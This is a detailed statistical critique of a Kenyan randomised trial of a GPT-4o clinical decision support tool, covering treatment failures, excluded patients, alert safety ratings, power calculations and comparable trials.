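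Six Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted as treatment failures. Two of them independently read a summary of each event, without knowing the officer's group, and judged whether it met the definition and was related to the original complaint. If they disagreed, a third decided. This prevents favouritism, but the panel could judge only events that had been detected. In the rollout, using a broad definition of error, physicians found one in about half of all treatments. In this trial, only 2% of patients had a treatment failure, although the definition included inappropriate prescriptions. The composite is therefore a poor measure of prescribing errors that caused no noticeable trouble within two weeks.

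### More failures, but lower adjusted odds

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinical officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. The odds of failure, meaning the number of patients with a failure divided by the number without one, were slightly higher with the tool (odds ratio 1.08). After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the tool but could be due to chance.

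People have therefore described the same result in two ways. NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives only the crude treatment failure rates, 2.2% and 2.0%.

The reversal probably happened because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. The trial randomised officers in blocks of four, six or eight, which keeps the groups similar in size overall but does not balance them within each clinic. At Kawangware, 329 of 353 patients saw an officer with the tool, compared with 90 of 675 at Pipeline. Patients at Zimmerman made up 23% of the tool group and 9% of the control group. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman, the tool group would look worse even if the tool helped.

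An invented example with two clinics shows how this works.

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 25 of 2,500 (1.0%) | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) | 80 of 2,500 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics | 85 of 4,000 (2.1%) | 92 of 4,000 (2.3%) |

The tool cuts failures by a fifth in each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher with the tool because most patients whose officers use it attend the clinic where failures are common. Comparing officers within the same clinic removes this problem.

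Differences between officers may also contribute. The crude rate counts every patient equally, so one busy officer with many failures can raise it noticeably. The adjusted model allows for this officer's patients failing more often for reasons unrelated to the tool. The article reports how many patients each clinic had but not how many failures, so readers can't tell how much each explanation matters.

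The adjusted estimate is the better guide, but with about 100 failures in each group, it depends heavily on the statistical model. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool. This is weaker support than it sounds, because there were only about 12 failures per clinic and the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. A further analysis gave an odds ratio of 0.72 (0.50 to 1.03), but it adjusted for the patient's diagnosis, which the tool may itself have changed.

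Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest and that large effects are unlikely. Their best estimate is modest, at about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. But the main confidence interval ranges from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure, which would be a large benefit, to an 8% increase.

### The 254 missing patients

Agweyu and colleagues call their main analysis *intention-to-treat*, which normally means keeping every patient in the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever happened later. But they left out 254 patients, 130 from the tool group and 124 from the control group. According to the trial's flow diagram, these patients had seen more than one officer from the same group. In the text, they instead explain that departures from the protocol had made it unclear who was exposed to the tool, and in the methods section they describe such patients as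 retained. They had already excluded another 306 patients who saw officers from both groups.

The similar numbers of exclusions in the two groups are reassuring, but the 254 excluded patients outnumber the treatment failures. Patients who see several officers may also be sicker than average. If 12 of those excluded from the control group and six of those excluded from the tool group had a treatment failure, adding the excluded patients back would make the crude rate 2.2% in both groups. An analysis that included them would show whether the exclusions affected the result.

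### Better notes, similar prescriptions

The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 consultations. With the tool, the odds of a higher rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.71 times for the treatment plan and 1.68 times for completeness. This fits the fall in errors that Korom and colleagues found in the rollout. Penda offered no extra incentives to use the tool during the trial, so coaching and rankings can't be the whole reason for the better notes, although some officers had presumably been coached earlier in the year.

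However, officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so the panel was partly rating text the model had written. More direct measures of care hardly changed.

| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a fever given an antibiotic | 79% | 76% |
| Patients with a fever whose antibiotic treatment was correct, including none | 46% | 42% |
| Antimalarial prescriptions without a positive test | 24% | 20% |
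| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 5.5% | 4.7% |
| Treatment started after that diagnosis | 23.5% | 17.4% |
| Malnutrition diagnosed in eligible children under five | 36% | 38% |
| Those children referred to a nutritionist | 29% | 34% |
| Patients classed as at risk of type 2 diabetes | 54% | 50% |

Only the last difference is statistically significant, and it favours the control group. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool helped officers recognise patients who already had diabetes and so would no longer count as at risk. But almost the same number of patients were diagnosed with diabetes in both groups (32 with the tool and 33 without). Chance is at least as good an explanation, since the researchers made nine such comparisons without correcting for the number of tests.

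Some of these results are too imprecise to be very informative. Only 315 patients had a fever high enough to enter the antibiotic analysis, and only 59 received an antimalarial. The result for high blood pressure is more informative because it covers more than 5,500 patients. Its confidence interval allows for at most a small increase in diagnoses, although an automatic check should catch a high reading in the record. PATH, which sponsored the trial, had also planned to examine whether the tool affected referrals to more advanced care (PATH, *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making*, 2025), but the trial article gives no overall referral rates.

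After adjustment, antibiotics cost an average of $0.15 less per patient with the tool, while running the model cost $0.04. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, and the $0.04 excludes the cost of building and maintaining the software. Patients in both groups were equally satisfied. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra three minutes seen in the rollout had almost disappeared.

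### A thousand red alerts

The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 (92%), neutral in 40 (4%) and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42 (4%). These results can't show that version 2 is safer than version 1, for which Agweyu and colleagues found potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of consultations. Their review covered long replies to clinicians who had asked for help, while this one covered only cases where the model flagged serious problems in the note.

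Officers followed the advice fully after 195 alerts, partly after 573 and not at all after 232. A diagram in the article gives the counts for each level of safety.

| Panel's rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (918 alerts) | 180 (20%) | 532 (58%) | 206 (22%) |
| Neutral (40 alerts) | 6 (15%) | 25 (63%) | 9 (23%) |
| Unsafe (42 alerts) | 9 (21%) | 16 (38%) | 17 (40%) |

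Officers at least partly followed 78% of the safe advice and 60% of the unsafe advice, but in the review of version 1, harmful advice appeared to have the higher adoption rate. One reason may be that an officer who ignores a red alert never counts as following it, whereas a version 1 reply that endorsed a bad plan could count as adopted. The new figures therefore suggest that Penda's officers can sometimes reject bad advice. However, they fully followed safe and unsafe advice at almost the same rate, and 42 unsafe alerts are too few for a precise comparison.

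Health workers in Nigeria distinguished less well between good and bad recommendations. Abaluck and colleagues had another LLM, GPT-5, classify each recommendation by whether it would bring the health worker's plan closer to that of the physician who examined the same patient. Health workers followed 37% of the recommendations that would have brought their plan closer to the physician's and 34% of those that would have moved it further away.

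The Kenyan panel also judged 716 of the 1,000 decisions (72%) not clinically justified, but the breakdown of these decisions does not suggest widespread disregard for good advice.

| What the officer did | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 180 | 15 |
| Followed it partly | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow it | 18 | 214 |

In two thirds of the unjustified decisions, the officer did part of what the alert advised. Suppose an alert about the invented woman recommends a pregnancy test, a fuller menstrual history and no antibiotic until the urine result is back. If the officer orders the pregnancy test but still prescribes the antibiotic before the result, the panel might call the decision unjustified, even though the test could save her life.

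The verdicts also closely match the safety ratings. The panel judged 180 cases of full adherence to be justified, the same number in which officers fully followed safe advice. The physicians may have reasoned that officers should follow all safe advice. If so, the 72% mostly repeats the adherence figures and adds little information about the officers' judgement. A physician reading the record can't see that the pharmacy had run out of a drug or that the patient refused a test.

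None of this measures reliance directly. The tool was switched off for the control group, so there are no hidden alerts to show how often officers would have made the same change unprompted. In the rollout, clinicians resolved some alerts they had never seen. Some of the 768 cases of full or partial adherence must be coincidences of this kind, but nobody knows how many. The review also leaves out green ticks, so it can't show how often the model approved a dangerous plan and the officer stopped checking.

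### Why 9,691 patients were too few

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. For a trial that randomises individual patients, a standard formula gives the number needed in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. With rates of 0.02 and 0.01, n is 7.85 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,316.

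Because patients shared officers, the researchers had to multiply this number by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of patients per officer and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of patients who share one. The researchers assumed a design effect of 1.5, which with 90 patients per officer implies a correlation of about 0.006. Multiplying 2,316 by 1.5 and allowing for the loss of 10% of patients gives about 3,860 per group, or 7,700 in all. The researchers set a somewhat higher target of 9,000.

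Halving the failure rate would be an unusually large effect for a tool that only comments on notes. The table shows the same calculation for smaller effects and rarer events.

| Outcome | Without the tool | With the tool | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 2% | 1% | 7,700 |
| Treatment failure | 2% | 1.5% | 36,000 |
| Treatment failure | 2% | 1.8% | 244,000 |
| Death or hospital admission | 0.4% | 0.2% | 39,000 |
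| Death or hospital admission | 0.4% | 0.3% | 182,000 |

The number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the difference it is meant to detect, so detecting half the difference takes roughly four times as many patients. If the tool reduces treatment failures by 23%, as the adjusted estimate suggests, a trial would need about 44,000 patients to have a good chance of showing it.

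After the trial's safety board first met, PATH hired two academics to work out how many patients the trial would need to study serious adverse events. They concluded that it would need more than 100,000, and the organisers decided not to extend it. Bilal Mateen, a co-author and PATH's chief AI officer, told NPR the figure was about 139,000. By the formula above, a trial of that size could detect a fall in deaths and hospital admissions from 0.4% to about 0.29%.

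The trial's result was imprecise mainly because Agweyu and colleagues had planned for a much larger effect than the tool seems to have. They partly blame a lower event rate than they expected, but the failure rate in the control group was 2.0%, exactly what they had assumed.

Finding 100,000 patients may be easier than finding enough clinicians. Penda records that many visits in about three months. If the same 103 officers saw all 100,000 patients, each officer would see about 970 and the design effect would rise to 6.5. The trial would provide as much information as one with 15,500 independent patients. The table assumes 90 patients per officer, so a trial of 182,000 patients would need about 2,000 officers.

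### No safety signal

There were 33 serious adverse events during the trial: 27 hospital admissions and six deaths. The panel concluded that the tool had caused none of them. In the main analysis, 14 patients in the tool group and 17 in the control group died or went into hospital.

The abstract describes the tool as safe, but the discussion includes the caveat that the lack of a difference is not evidence that care is equally safe with and without it. The adjusted odds ratio for death or hospital admission was 0.77, with a confidence interval of 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool could have prevented most of these events or nearly doubled them. At the upper limit, about three more patients per 1,000 would die or be admitted to hospital.

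The panel's finding of no link is reassuring about obvious harms, such as a fatal dose that the model recommended. If the panel would have recognised every injury the tool caused, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the injury rate at about one in 1,560, based on no injuries among 4,693 patients. In a network with 1,000 visits a day, a rate just below that limit could still mean a few injured patients each week. Some harms are also nearly impossible to recognise, such as those that result when a green tick stops an officer from checking.

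To support a claim of safety, researchers normally run a *non-inferiority* test. Before the trial, they set a margin, which is the largest increase in harm they would accept, and then check whether the confidence interval rules out a larger one. Agweyu and colleagues set no margin. In the main analysis, the result for treatment failure would have met a fairly strict margin, because the upper end of its confidence interval is an 8% increase in the odds. The results for deaths and hospital admissions would have failed almost any margin that a patient would accept. The trial also excluded people who needed emergency treatment, for whom bad advice could do the most damage.

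### What a trial of GPT-4o says about newer models

The trial tested the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. The results appeared nearly a year after the last patient joined, and by then OpenAI and its competitors had released much stronger models. Agweyu and colleagues describe their findings as a benchmark for one point in time, not a fixed estimate of what such tools can do.

A better model would probably give better advice, but whether patients would benefit is less clear. The panel rated 92% of the red alerts as safe, and officers fully followed only a fifth of that safe advice. Improving the other 8% would do little to make officers follow advice, or to help the many patients who would have recovered anyway. A newer model could help more by flagging dangers that GPT-4o marked green, or by raising fewer unhelpful alerts so that officers paid more attention to the rest. Vyonne Njeri, the clinical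 officer at Penda who credited the tool with catching a child's heart problem, told NPR that its recommendations were helpful about half the time and seldom wrong.

The safety results may not hold for a new model either, because it may return red for different reasons, write longer advice or make rarer but more convincing mistakes. Repeating a trial of this size for every release is impractical. Researchers could instead run each new model on stored notes and have physicians compare its alerts with the old ones. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release the notes, the model's output and the ratings for the 2,000 consultations that the panel reviewed, which would make this possible. This comparison would show how the advice had changed, but not how officers would respond to it.

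### Other trials with patient outcomes

Few other trials have tested whether LLM support for clinicians improves patients' health. The Chinese referral chatbot trial by Tao and colleagues measured consultation time and ratings. In the Nigerian study, physicians treated every patient without relying on the LLM, so its advice could not affect anyone's recovery. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a randomised trial that measured documentation time with PEACH, an LLM tool for care around the time of surgery. When clinicians did not use PEACH on days assigned to it, the researchers counted those cases in the comparison group. This undermines the randomisation, because clinicians may skip a tool for particular kinds of patient. *Digital Educational Strategies to Implement Evidence-Based Care for Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease*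 found no trials showing that generative AI improves blood pressure, cholesterol or other outcomes in heart disease.

The closest counterpart to the Kenyan trial comes from two emergency departments in San Diego. In *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, Boussina, Allison and colleagues (2026) randomised 66 physicians who treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, checked each patient's record at discharge against a 63-step national quality measure. Three experts confirmed or corrected the result, and physicians in the intervention group received an email explaining what they had missed. The emails came too late to change those patients' care, but they might improve the care of later patients.

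Compliance with the measure was 82.9% among the 180 patients whose physicians received this feedback and 70.1% among the other 121, an adjusted difference of 13.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 23.4). Intensive care admissions and deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly, but the trial was far too small to detect a plausible difference in deaths. Most of the gain came from a rule about giving a large volume of fluid, which physicians can also satisfy by recording a good reason to give less. As in Kenya, better records may account for much of the improvement. Boussina and colleagues add that no good evidence links compliance with this measure to survival, so even a real change in treatment might not have saved lives.

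Decision support can reduce deaths in the right setting. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a trial of 15,965 hospital patients in which software read each patient's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and warned the physician if the risk of death was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the group with warnings died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The software was not an LLM, but the trial had an advantage over the Kenyan one because deaths were far more common. It also randomised individual patients, so it did not need thousands of clinicians.

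Researchers are now planning LLM trials in similarly sick patients. *Nurse-Led Large Language Model Chatbot for Predicting and Preventing Complications* is a protocol for a trial of a chatbot that helps nurses monitor patients after heart bypass surgery. PaidTrials' *Point-of-Care AI Assistance and Critical Care Outcomes* describes a trial in intensive care that will give clinicians advice from ChatGPT-5 when a patient is admitted. Its target is about 1,000 patients, with medical errors as the main outcome and deaths within 90 days as a secondary one. If 25% of these patients would normally die, a trial of that size could detect a fall to just under 18%, ignoring clustering, but would probably miss a smaller benefit.

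The intensive care trial may provide more information about reliance than the Kenyan trial did. According to Syfrah's listing, the researchers may also run the model for control patients without showing clinicians its output, as Penda did in the rollout.
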